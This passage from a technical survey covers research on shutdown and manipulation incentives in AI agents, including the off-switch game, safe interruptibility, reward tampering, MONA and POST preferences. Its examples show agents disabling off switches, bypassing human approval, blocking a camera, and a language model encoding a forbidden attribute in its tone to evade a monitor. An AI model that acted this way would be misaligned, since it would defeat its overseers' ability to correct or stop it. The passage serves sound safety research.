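The drawback is that the robot misjudges the risks. It treats every wristband at the bar as if staff had checked it, although they checked only one in a hundred. Even if the penalty for serving a teenager were 10 points instead of 1, the robot would still serve everyone with a wristband, a third of whom are underage, because it would lose points only for serving a teenager whom staff had checked, and such a teenager never has a wristband.

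### Effective disbelief

Effective disbelief makes an agent act as if an unriggable event Z could never happen. The designer doesn't have to tamper with the agent's beliefs. It is enough to pay a constant c whenever Z happens and the ordinary reward R when it doesn't:

$$R' = I_Z\,c + (1 - I_Z)R$$

The expected value of R′ under a policy π is

$$P(Z)\,c + (1 - P(Z))\,E[R \mid \text{not } Z; \pi]$$

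Since Z is unriggable, the agent can change only the last factor. It therefore chooses the policy that is best if Z doesn't happen, just as an agent convinced that Z was impossible would. This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13. The agent would accept a bet in which it would lose a million points if Z happened and gain one point otherwise, because its reward if Z happened would be c whether or not it had bet.

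For the robot, Z is the event that staff don't check the customer, and c is 0. The robot then acts as if staff check everybody and so will remove any wristband it gives to a teenager. With the original reward, the robot would behave this way only if staff actually checked more than three-quarters of customers.

These are the robot's expected rewards at the door under each method, in 300ths of a point:

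| Reward | Looks adult: give / refuse / ask for ID | Looks underage: give / refuse / ask for ID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 298 / 0 / −100 | 296 / 0 / −200 |
| Policy counterfactual | 100 / 98 / −100 | −2 / 0 / −200 |
| Causal counterfactual | 1 / 0 / −298 | −1 / 0 / −299 |
| Effective disbelief | 1 / 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 / −2 |

The robot does best under the original reward by giving wristbands to people who look underage, but it does best under the other three rewards by refusing them.

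The last row also shows how acting on a false probability can distort other choices. Asking for ID is now only slightly worse than judging by looks, because the robot acts as if staff will catch every mistake. If asking for ID lost the robot 0.2 points instead of 1, it would ask everybody, to avoid a penalty that it treats as 1/3 of a point on average when the real average is 1/300.

The method also fails if the agent can influence Z. When someone looks adult, the robot expects to earn 1/3 of a point if staff check them and nothing if they don't. If the robot could call staff over, it would have an incentive to do so.

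### Counterfactual goals

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* extends the policy counterfactual to agents that learn their goals. It starts from any learning process ρ, even a riggable one, and a default policy π. For each possible environment μ, the agent works out which histories the default policy would produce and which goals ρ would assign to them:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi}, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

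The new rule η_π assigns goals to environments, so the new process is uninfluenceable by definition. The agent's actual actions can only help it learn which environment it is in.

The comparison agent in the gridworld worked this way. Its default policy was to walk east to its mother, so its goal was whatever she would have said if it had done so. In the chess example, if the default policy were to leave the goals alone, the agent would have the intended goal even if it swapped them.

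The choice of default policy determines the answers to questions that the original process left open. For example, a default of walking to the father would have made him the authority. It can also be hard to know what would have happened without the agent. After running for a year, an agent may have changed its users' lives so much that nobody can say what they would otherwise have written in the envelope. The counterfactual oracle avoids this difficulty because its system actually hides some answers, so the designers can observe the condition they reward.

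Correcting the agent is also a problem. If users change their minds because of something the agent did, it treats their new instructions only as evidence of what they would have wanted under the default policy. The paper suggests looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify while the agent is running.

### The off-switch game

An agent can also have a reward that doesn't depend on the shutdown button, and treat a press as information about that reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose reward is how much its action benefits a particular person. The person knows how good the action would be but can't fully describe their preferences, so the robot is uncertain how much the action would benefit them.

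The robot has three options. It can act at once, for example after disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling the person what it plans to do and letting them either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A rational person would allow the action only if it was good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because the person's veto prevents an expected loss of 4.

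If U is the action's value, the general incentive to defer, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta = \min\{E[U \mid U > 0]\,P(U > 0),\; E[-U \mid U < 0]\,P(U < 0)\}$$

This quantity is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the example, it is the smaller of 6 and 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

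The robot wouldn't gain by talking the person into approving everything, because deferring would then be worth only 2. It also treats the person differently from a random power cut. If chance alone allowed the action 60% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot would prefer to act at once. By contrast, an agent with a compensating payment is indifferent to a press and can't learn from it that its plan is bad.

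The game treats the person's preferences as fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that manipulates people by changing what they want, as Bob's recommender did.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler might press an off switch for no good reason, so the car shouldn't offer one. More generally, they prove that a robot certain of an action's value should defer to a person only if that person is perfectly rational.

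Their model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The incentive to defer is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 B - |m|\,P(C)$$

B measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because people tend to approve better actions, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random.

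Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove the assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and of human error. They need only the probability that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and how often the person errs in each case. If the person wrongly vetoes a fraction v of good actions and wrongly allows a fraction w of bad ones, then

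$$\text{value of deferring} = P(\text{good})(1-v)G - P(\text{bad})\,wL$$

Deferring is better than acting at once if the person's correct vetoes prevent more loss than their mistaken vetoes cause. In the example, deferring to an overcautious person who blocks half of the good actions and all of the bad ones is worth 3, compared with 2 for acting at once. Deferring to a careless person who allows every good action and half of the bad ones is worth 4. Deferring to someone who never blocks a good action is never worse than acting at once, however many bad actions they allow.

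If both kinds of mistake are equally common, the robot tolerates fewer of them as it becomes more confident:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Robot defers if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

A robot that keeps learning about a person's preferences will therefore tend to defer less. People want this from the car with the toddler, if its confidence is justified. An overconfident robot loses its incentive to defer when people most need to correct it.

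Designers could respond by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this makes it less useful. The robot was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

They also acknowledge that the person is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with another source might disable its switch, find out whether the action was good, and then decide for itself. In the original example, if the person is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5, while finding out the truth independently, with no loss of reward, is worth 6.

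The robot must also lose little or nothing by asking. In the last row of the table, deferring gains only 0.1 even if the person never errs, so a robot that loses more than 0.1 by waiting for an answer will act without asking.

### When the robot starts from the wrong beliefs

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens if the designers make a mistake in the robot's code. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) covers robots that serve a person while learning what that person wants, as in the off-switch game.

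In the paper's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so this robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, even though it can learn about their preferences from the recommendation.

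The error causes a loss of 50 in one case in twenty, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is below zero whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. The theorem about rational people doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot correctly understands how the person's preferences determine the value of its actions.

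The paper compares this robot with one whose code forces it to shut down whenever someone tells it to. The person can then recommend the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one instead, shut it down before the loss occurs. This earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will bypass the point where people can give the shutdown instruction if it is able to, and the average then falls below zero again.

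One reply is to make the robot uncertain enough that it always considers that its reward function might be wrong. The paper answers that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is computationally intractable, so it would have to use approximations that are also free of serious errors. People want a shutdown button for cases where other safeguards have failed, so the paper argues for designs that rely on one small, verified module instead of all of the robot's beliefs.

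Even so, the off-switch game gives a well-specified robot a reason to leave the button alone. Forced shutdown doesn't, so it needs another way to stop the robot from avoiding the button. Designers could combine the two, but if the robot had a way around the button, the combination would still depend on the robot's beliefs.

### When the robot knows something the person does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person rational and the payoff shared. They find that the robot may still do best by bypassing the person.

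In their main example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is an older or a newer type, but the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
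|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person can base their decision only on their operating system. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so they refuse, and 2 on version 2.0, so they agree. The overall average payoff is 1.

The assistant does better by running older code without asking and asking only about newer code. Older code then earns 3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the person knows that the code is new, so they refuse it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, where it earns 5. The average rises to 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

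The assistant bypasses the person to serve them, so this isn't obviously a problem. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything people want. Someone might want to approve every deletion, even if that makes some deletions go less well.

In this game, always deferring is an optimal policy for the assistant if the person knows everything that it knows, and the assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything that the person knows. But the assistant doesn't always defer more as the person learns more.

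In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The extra information raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but only if the assistant asks less often. Garber and colleagues also construct cases where giving the assistant less information makes it defer less.

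If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, communication solves the problem, because the person can then make every decision. Limited communication may make the problem worse. In one family of examples, adding one message to the set of messages the assistant can choose from changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. The model has only one round of play, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

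They also consider a person who doesn't think about why the assistant is asking. In the files example, this person would not infer from the question that the code is new. The assistant can still defer less when this person knows more, but now giving the person more information can even lower the average payoff. So an assistant that could choose what this person sees might have a reason to keep them less informed, even though both want the same outcome.

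## Can the incentive be removed in how the agent plans and learns?

Designers can also change how the agent chooses its actions, without changing the reward or the event. If an agent ignores any reward it would gain through an event, it has no reason to change the event, even if it easily could. To build such an agent, the designer must work out which of its gains come through the event, and can use a causal influence diagram to do so.

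### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and its reward. Squares stand for decisions, circles for other variables and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a square means the agent knows that variable when it decides, and any other arrow means one variable may affect another.

A small diagram of the wristband robot's decision at the door has a square for the decision, a circle for whether the customer has a wristband at the bar, and a diamond for the drink reward. One arrow runs from the decision to the wristband and another from the wristband to the reward. A third runs from the customer's age to the wristband, because staff correct some mistakes, but no arrow runs from the decision to the age.

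Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that, in a diagram with one decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable if and only if a directed path leads from the decision, through that variable, to a reward. The robot's diagram has such a path through the wristband but not through the customer's age.

Their formal definition compares two expected rewards. An agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

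$$E[U_{X_d}] \ne E[U]$$

Here U is the agent's total reward, and U_{X_d} is the total reward the agent would receive if X took the value it would have had under d while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. Both averages are conditional on the agent's observations.

When a customer looks underage, the robot's best action is to give them a wristband, which earns 296/300. Suppose instead that the customer's wristband turned out as if the robot had refused, but the robot still risked the penalty for giving it. The robot would earn 1/300 from drinks and lose 2/300 in penalties, for a total of −1/300. The difference is 297/300, the same manipulation incentive as before.

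If the diagram has no path through X, then either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the reward, so the two averages are equal whatever the numbers are, and there is no incentive. A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one, because its effects can cancel, as they do when a compensating payment is added. The diagram also doesn't show how large an incentive is.

The test also depends on the diagram being correct. Designers know some of the arrows because they built the reward, but if they overlook one, they may wrongly conclude that the agent has no incentive. Even with a correct diagram, the test doesn't show whether a trained system acts on an incentive. *Agent Incentives* analyzes what an optimal agent could gain by controlling a variable, whereas *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent's intention in terms of its reasons for choosing its policy.

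Finally, an agent can change a variable that it has no incentive to control. A delivery robot that gains nothing from waking the neighbours may still wake them every morning. Cutting the path stops the agent from using the event as a means to reward, but doesn't stop it from affecting the event by accident.

### Planning with today's reward function

When the event is a change to the agent's reward function, designers can remove the incentive to cause it by having the agent judge the whole future by its current reward function. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

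At each time k, the agent simulates possible futures and scores every step of them with its current reward function, Θ_k, even the steps that come after a predicted change. It takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again with whatever reward function it has at the next step. In symbols, it replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

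where S_t is the state of the world at time t.

This isn't enough by itself, because the agent may realise that a new reward function would change its later actions. Suppose a robot will collect 10 rocks if nobody corrects its reward function, or 15 diamonds if somebody does. Its current function gives 1 for each rock and nothing for diamonds, and the corrected function does the reverse:

| How the robot plans | Value without a correction | Value with a correction | Incentive |
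|---|---|---|---|
| Scores later steps with the later reward function | 10 | 15 | Cause the correction |
| Uses the current function and expects its later actions to change | 10 | 0 | Prevent the correction |
| Uses the current function and assumes that it will keep following it | 10 | 10 | None |

Everitt and colleagues work out what each kind of agent would do in a small gridworld. The agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks over diamonds. A user stands in its way and corrects the function if the agent walks past. Two squares switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal agent of the first kind makes both values +1 and collects everything. An agent that expects its later actions to change avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores the change walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

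The agent that ignores changes to its goal can't prepare for them. It might spend the morning pushing rocks into the goal area and the afternoon pushing them out again. An agent that expected the correction might have left the rocks alone, and might also be more careful to avoid damage that would be penalized under a later goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn its goal by an uninfluenceable process and plan for the different goals it might learn, but it would ignore future changes to the learning process. If the process went wrong, people could replace it without the agent resisting.

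The guarantee requires that the stored reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can read the function, the agent may gain by rewriting it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world, not on which function the agent has stored.

Even when these assumptions hold, the agent does nothing to protect its reward function. If the shortest route to the rocks crossed a square that switched their value, the agent would walk over it. If the user stood one step off the route, the agent wouldn't make the detour to receive a correction. An agent that expects its later actions to change would guard against accidental changes to its reward function, but it would also resist the user's corrections.

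### Leaving out gains that pass through the event

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the approach from the reward function to any variable that designers don't want the agent to use as a means to an end. They call a variable, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to cause harm by influencing it deliberately.

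The designer first chooses a default action. For each action a that the agent might take, the agent predicts how the delicate variable Z would develop after the default action, and then how everything else would develop after a if Z followed that default course. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward in this mixed prediction:

$$E[U_{a,\,Z_{\text{default}}}]$$

In the simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. When the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path.

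However, the agent doesn't try to keep the person on the path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also consider an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short way, which raises its average reward to 1.43. If each push counted as a loss of 11, the average would be 0.9, compared with −1 for the standard agent. A penalty for pushing would also solve this example, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

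They also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, again with population-based training. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender earn loyalty by serving users well. To decide which recommenders to copy, they calculated scores with one of three substitutes for users' actual interests:

- the interests users had at the start
- the interests they would have developed if the recommendations had been random
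- the interests predicted by a simple rule for how tastes change

All three versions slowed the change in users' interests over 100 runs, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. They added less than 15% to the training time.

But users' interests still changed. Every recommender in this simulation shifts them, and accurate ones do so faster by showing people the same topics more often. The method removed the incentive to shift interests, but not this side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore require the delicate variable to be *stable*, meaning that an agent is unlikely to harm it without trying. If the articles that interest someone most also happen to radicalise them, for example, a recommender can do harm without any incentive to change their views. One counterexample shows that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is much harder.

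The method also requires someone to decide which variables are delicate, which is partly a moral choice, and it needs a causal model that lets the agent predict what would have happened to those variables by default. Experiments generally can't settle such predictions beyond a single step. Suppose a good recommendation makes someone more loyal, and loyalty leads to more clicks but also changes their interests. To count the extra clicks without the effect of changed interests, an experimenter would need the person to be more loyal when clicking but only as loyal as before when forming interests. That is possible in a simulator but not in an experiment with real people.

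A simpler version is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from what users liked beforehand. Everitt and colleagues show that the reward then no longer depends on how the recommender's posts change users' opinions. But the model must predict what users would click on if their opinions hadn't changed. If its training data came from people whose opinions earlier posts had changed, it could reward the recommender for posts that appeal only to users whose opinions have changed. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how people respond to each post on its own.

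### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Many learning agents, such as the Q-learning agent that chose between its parents, don't plan with a causal model. A small difference in how they update their reward estimates can determine whether they learn to avoid interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, carrying boxes earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside even though its designers wanted it to go out.

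Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When somebody presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as stopping, and learns from the result as if it had chosen those actions itself.

Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both store their estimate for action a in state s as Q(s, a). After each step, they move the old estimate towards a new target:

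$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{next})$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there, even if an interruption forced it.

Consider a single job with no discount, in which going outside earns nothing at first, carrying a box then earns 1, and a forced stop earns 0:

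| Algorithm | Learned value of going outside | Value of sorting inside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The larger of 1 and 0, which is 1 | 0.6 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | The average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5 | 0.6 | Stay inside |

The Q-learning robot learns from the interruptions that stopping earns nothing, but it doesn't lower its estimate for carrying a box. This works only because it records each interruption as a different action. If it recorded each one as a failed attempt to carry a box, Q-learning would also learn a value of 0.5 and stay inside.

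Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa has it after a simple change. They also prove that even an idealised agent, which learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can have it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning and Sarsa may differ in the same way when the reward function changes, with Q-learning ignoring future changes and some versions of Sarsa taking them into account.

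The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Constant interruptions would prevent this exploration, because an agent that is always stopped at the same place never learns what would have happened next. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, but less often as it learns. Under one of their schedules, a button press in a state visited n times takes effect with a probability of up to 1 − c/√n. If c is 1, that limit is 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. Even rare failures could be unacceptable for an emergency button.

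The result also describes behavior in the limit of endless learning. Before then, an agent can behave differently for a long time, as Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agent did when it kept cooperating although it should have defected.

Ignoring interruptions when learning reduces the reward the agent actually gets. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states, where each reward counts half as much as the one before it. The policy that is best without interruptions is worth 2 when there are none, but less than 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time. Staying in the state without interruptions is worth 1.8, but a safely interruptible agent still learns the first policy.

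Such an agent has no reason to avoid the button or to keep it working. If the warehouse robot's quickest route outside damaged the receiver for the stop signal, the robot would still take that route.

### Approving each step without waiting for the result

An agent that maximizes only the reward for its current step gains nothing from an event that raises only later rewards. But it would also be useless for most long tasks, because many useful steps bring no immediate reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tries to avoid this by adding approval to the agent's immediate reward. The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful each step will be for the rest of the task.

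Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its current step plus all the rewards it expects later. MONA trains it to maximise only

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r^A is the overseer's approval. Later rewards no longer count towards the current decision, so by the graphical test, the agent has no incentive to control later states. It still has an incentive to control the current reward and approval, for example by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

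Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings where an early step can make later rewards easier to get. Both kinds used the same rewards for each step. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model made by Google, and the third was a gridworld.

| Setting | Early step that can pay off later | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
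| Programming | Writing tests that are easy to pass | Wrote trivial tests and poor code | Wrote better code |
| Loan decisions | Hiding the applicant's nationality in a summary | Used nationality | Didn't use nationality |
| Boxes and a camera | Blocking the camera | Blocked it and scored twice | Scored once, as intended |

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness, and the reward for the code depended on how many of the tests it passed. In ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards, but MONA did better on separate tests that the model hadn't written. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so its scores don't reflect its normal ability.

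In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to approve it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but a monitor that checked the summaries for references to nationality found almost none. The model had encoded nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's hardly changed.

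In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid nationality. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, so the monitor may not have taught it to do so.

In the gridworld, the agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score with both boxes. Agents that planned only one step ahead and received accurate approval didn't learn to block the camera, but agents that planned further ahead did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even when the errors were large, the researchers could find a planning distance at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

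### What the overseer may look at

MONA depends on keeping the actual results of the agent's actions out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when those results are included. They passed each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent's reward still covered only one step, but because the approval now included the gain from a later step, the agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries.

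Better predictions can bring back the same problem. If an overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would work, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would be effective. The designer therefore has to make approval depend on whether the overseer understands why a step is useful, not just on whether it will lead to reward.

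This limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move wouldn't approve it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA doesn't reduce performance if the approval perfectly predicts the value of each step under the best policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after that step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and correct most cheating.

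MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers can shorten the steps so that the overseer can judge them more reliably, but a very capable agent might be able to do serious harm even in a short step.

An agent trained with MONA can also set up a later gain by accident. If pushing a box along an approved route happened to block the camera, the agent might then take the immediate reward for a second box. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to stumble on such an opportunity than to find one by planning, but they can't prove it will never happen by accident. MONA can't remove motives that a model acquired elsewhere in its training.

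## Can an agent be trained to have no preference about the event?

A compensating reward makes an agent value two outcomes equally, but adding a little value to either one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes training agents to leave the two outcomes unranked instead, so that a bonus for one doesn't create a preference for it.

People also lack preferences between some options. Someone choosing between two identical tins of soup has no preference, but a penny off either tin would make them prefer it. Someone choosing between careers as a teacher and a violinist may also have no preference, but an extra £100 a year for teaching probably wouldn't make them prefer teaching. Decision theorists call the first person *indifferent* and say the second has a *preferential gap*. An agent's preferences are *complete* if they contain no preferential gaps.

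Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. Improving X slightly can show whether a lack of preference is a tie or a gap, because the agent will then always choose X if the options were tied but may still choose either if there was a gap.

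### Why Thornley gives up complete preferences

Under the six assumptions listed earlier, Thornley's first theorem shows that an agent with any preference about whether people press the button will reliably act on that preference. One remedy is an agent with no preference either way, but his second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can't be indifferent in this way and still be useful.

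A simple version of the second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. It also assumes that, for some pair of histories in which shutdown comes at the same time, the agent prefers one to the other. Without such preferences, the agent wouldn't care how well it did its task.

Suppose an agent's task is to make money, and it prefers more money to less. It could be shut down next week having made $1, $2, $3 or $4, or people could shut it down tonight. If the agent has no gaps, tonight's shutdown can tie with at most one of the four later shutdowns, because if it tied with both $2 and $3, for example, then $2 and $3 would also tie. The agent must therefore have a preference between tonight's shutdown and at least three of the later ones. Each of those preferences can give it a reason to prevent or cause a press.

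Transitivity and competence are hard to give up in a useful agent, so Thornley (2025) gives up completeness in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He calls his proposal Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a complete history, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent ranks many pairs of trajectories with the same length, but no pair with different lengths. The money-making agent would still prefer $4 to $3 if shutdown came tonight in both cases, but it wouldn't rank either amount against a million dollars it could make by staying on until next week.

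### From certain outcomes to gambles

POST is not enough to make an agent safe, because an agent that could choose between certain shutdown now and certain shutdown later would sometimes choose to delay. Thornley and colleagues reply that a capable agent is never certain when it will be shut down. Blocking the shutdown button only makes an early shutdown less likely, so the agent is choosing between gambles in which it could run for any length of time.

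For example, an agent might earn 10 on each day that it runs. Blocking the button would lower its total earnings by 1 but make a second day much more likely:

| Action | Earnings if shut down after day one | Earnings if shut down after day two | Chance of a second day | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 0.9 | 18 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because the manipulation incentive is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and blocking reduces its reward by only 1. The designers want an agent that compares 10 with 9 and 20 with 19, and leaves the button alone because it gets more reward that way whenever shutdown comes. Such an agent never gives up reward to shift probability between shutdown times, a property Thornley and colleagues call *neutrality*.

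Neutrality doesn't follow from POST alone. An agent could choose at random between histories of different lengths when it was certain which history each choice would produce, but maximise its expected earnings when it was uncertain. This agent would satisfy POST and still block the button. Thornley and colleagues therefore add assumptions that they think capable agents will probably satisfy.

Three of these assumptions extend POST from histories to gambles. The agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Its preferences are never circular. And if it has any preferences between gambles whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it prefers a gamble that is better in most cases and worse in none.

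That last kind of preference looks harmless, but it leads to a circle. In this example from their proof, each option gives an amount of money and a day of shutdown in three equally likely cases:

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, day 1 | $3, day 1 | $3, day 1 |
| B | $2, day 1 | $2, day 1 | $5, day 2 |
| C | $1, day 1 | $4, day 2 | $4, day 2 |
| D | $3, day 2 | $3, day 2 | $3, day 2 |
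| E | $5, day 1 | $2, day 2 | $2, day 2 |
| F | $4, day 1 | $4, day 1 | $1, day 2 |

Each option is better than the one below it in two cases, and the agent can't rank them in the remaining case because the lengths differ. F is better than A in the same way, so preferences based on these comparisons would form a circle. To avoid this, the agent must have no preferences of this kind, so it can rank only gambles that have exactly the same possible lengths.

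The argument depends mostly on its final assumption, that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to shift the odds between them. Thornley and colleagues imagine an ice cream shop that chooses each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer who has no preference between the flavours wouldn't pay the staff a dollar to bias the wheel.

They argue that training will teach agents the same lesson. A coffee-fetching agent that bribed a barista to hand it a particular one of two identical cups would waste its user's money, so its trainers would reward it less. But the cups are tied, whereas early and late shutdown are unranked, so the agent would have to generalize from tied options to unranked ones.

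They also argue that an agent that uses resources to shift the odds is wasting them. Suppose that half the time, the agent can freely choose an early or a late shutdown, and it chooses each equally often. The other half of the time, it uses resources to raise the chance of a late shutdown from 0.4 to 0.6. The overall chance of a late shutdown is then 0.55. The agent could get the same overall chance without using any resources if it left the 0.4 unchanged and chose a late shutdown 70% of the time when it can choose freely.

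This argument relies on free choices, but Thornley and colleagues also claim that capable agents never face a free choice between histories of different lengths that are each guaranteed if chosen. For the argument to work, the agent would need free choices between gambles and would have to choose between those at random too, which POST doesn't guarantee. Thornley and colleagues describe their case for neutrality as plausible but somewhat speculative, and propose testing it experimentally.

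A neutral agent won't resist shutdown if resisting uses up time or energy that it could have spent on its task. Thornley and colleagues think resisting does so in almost all situations. An exception could be when the agent has a use for the button's hardware, as in an earlier example.

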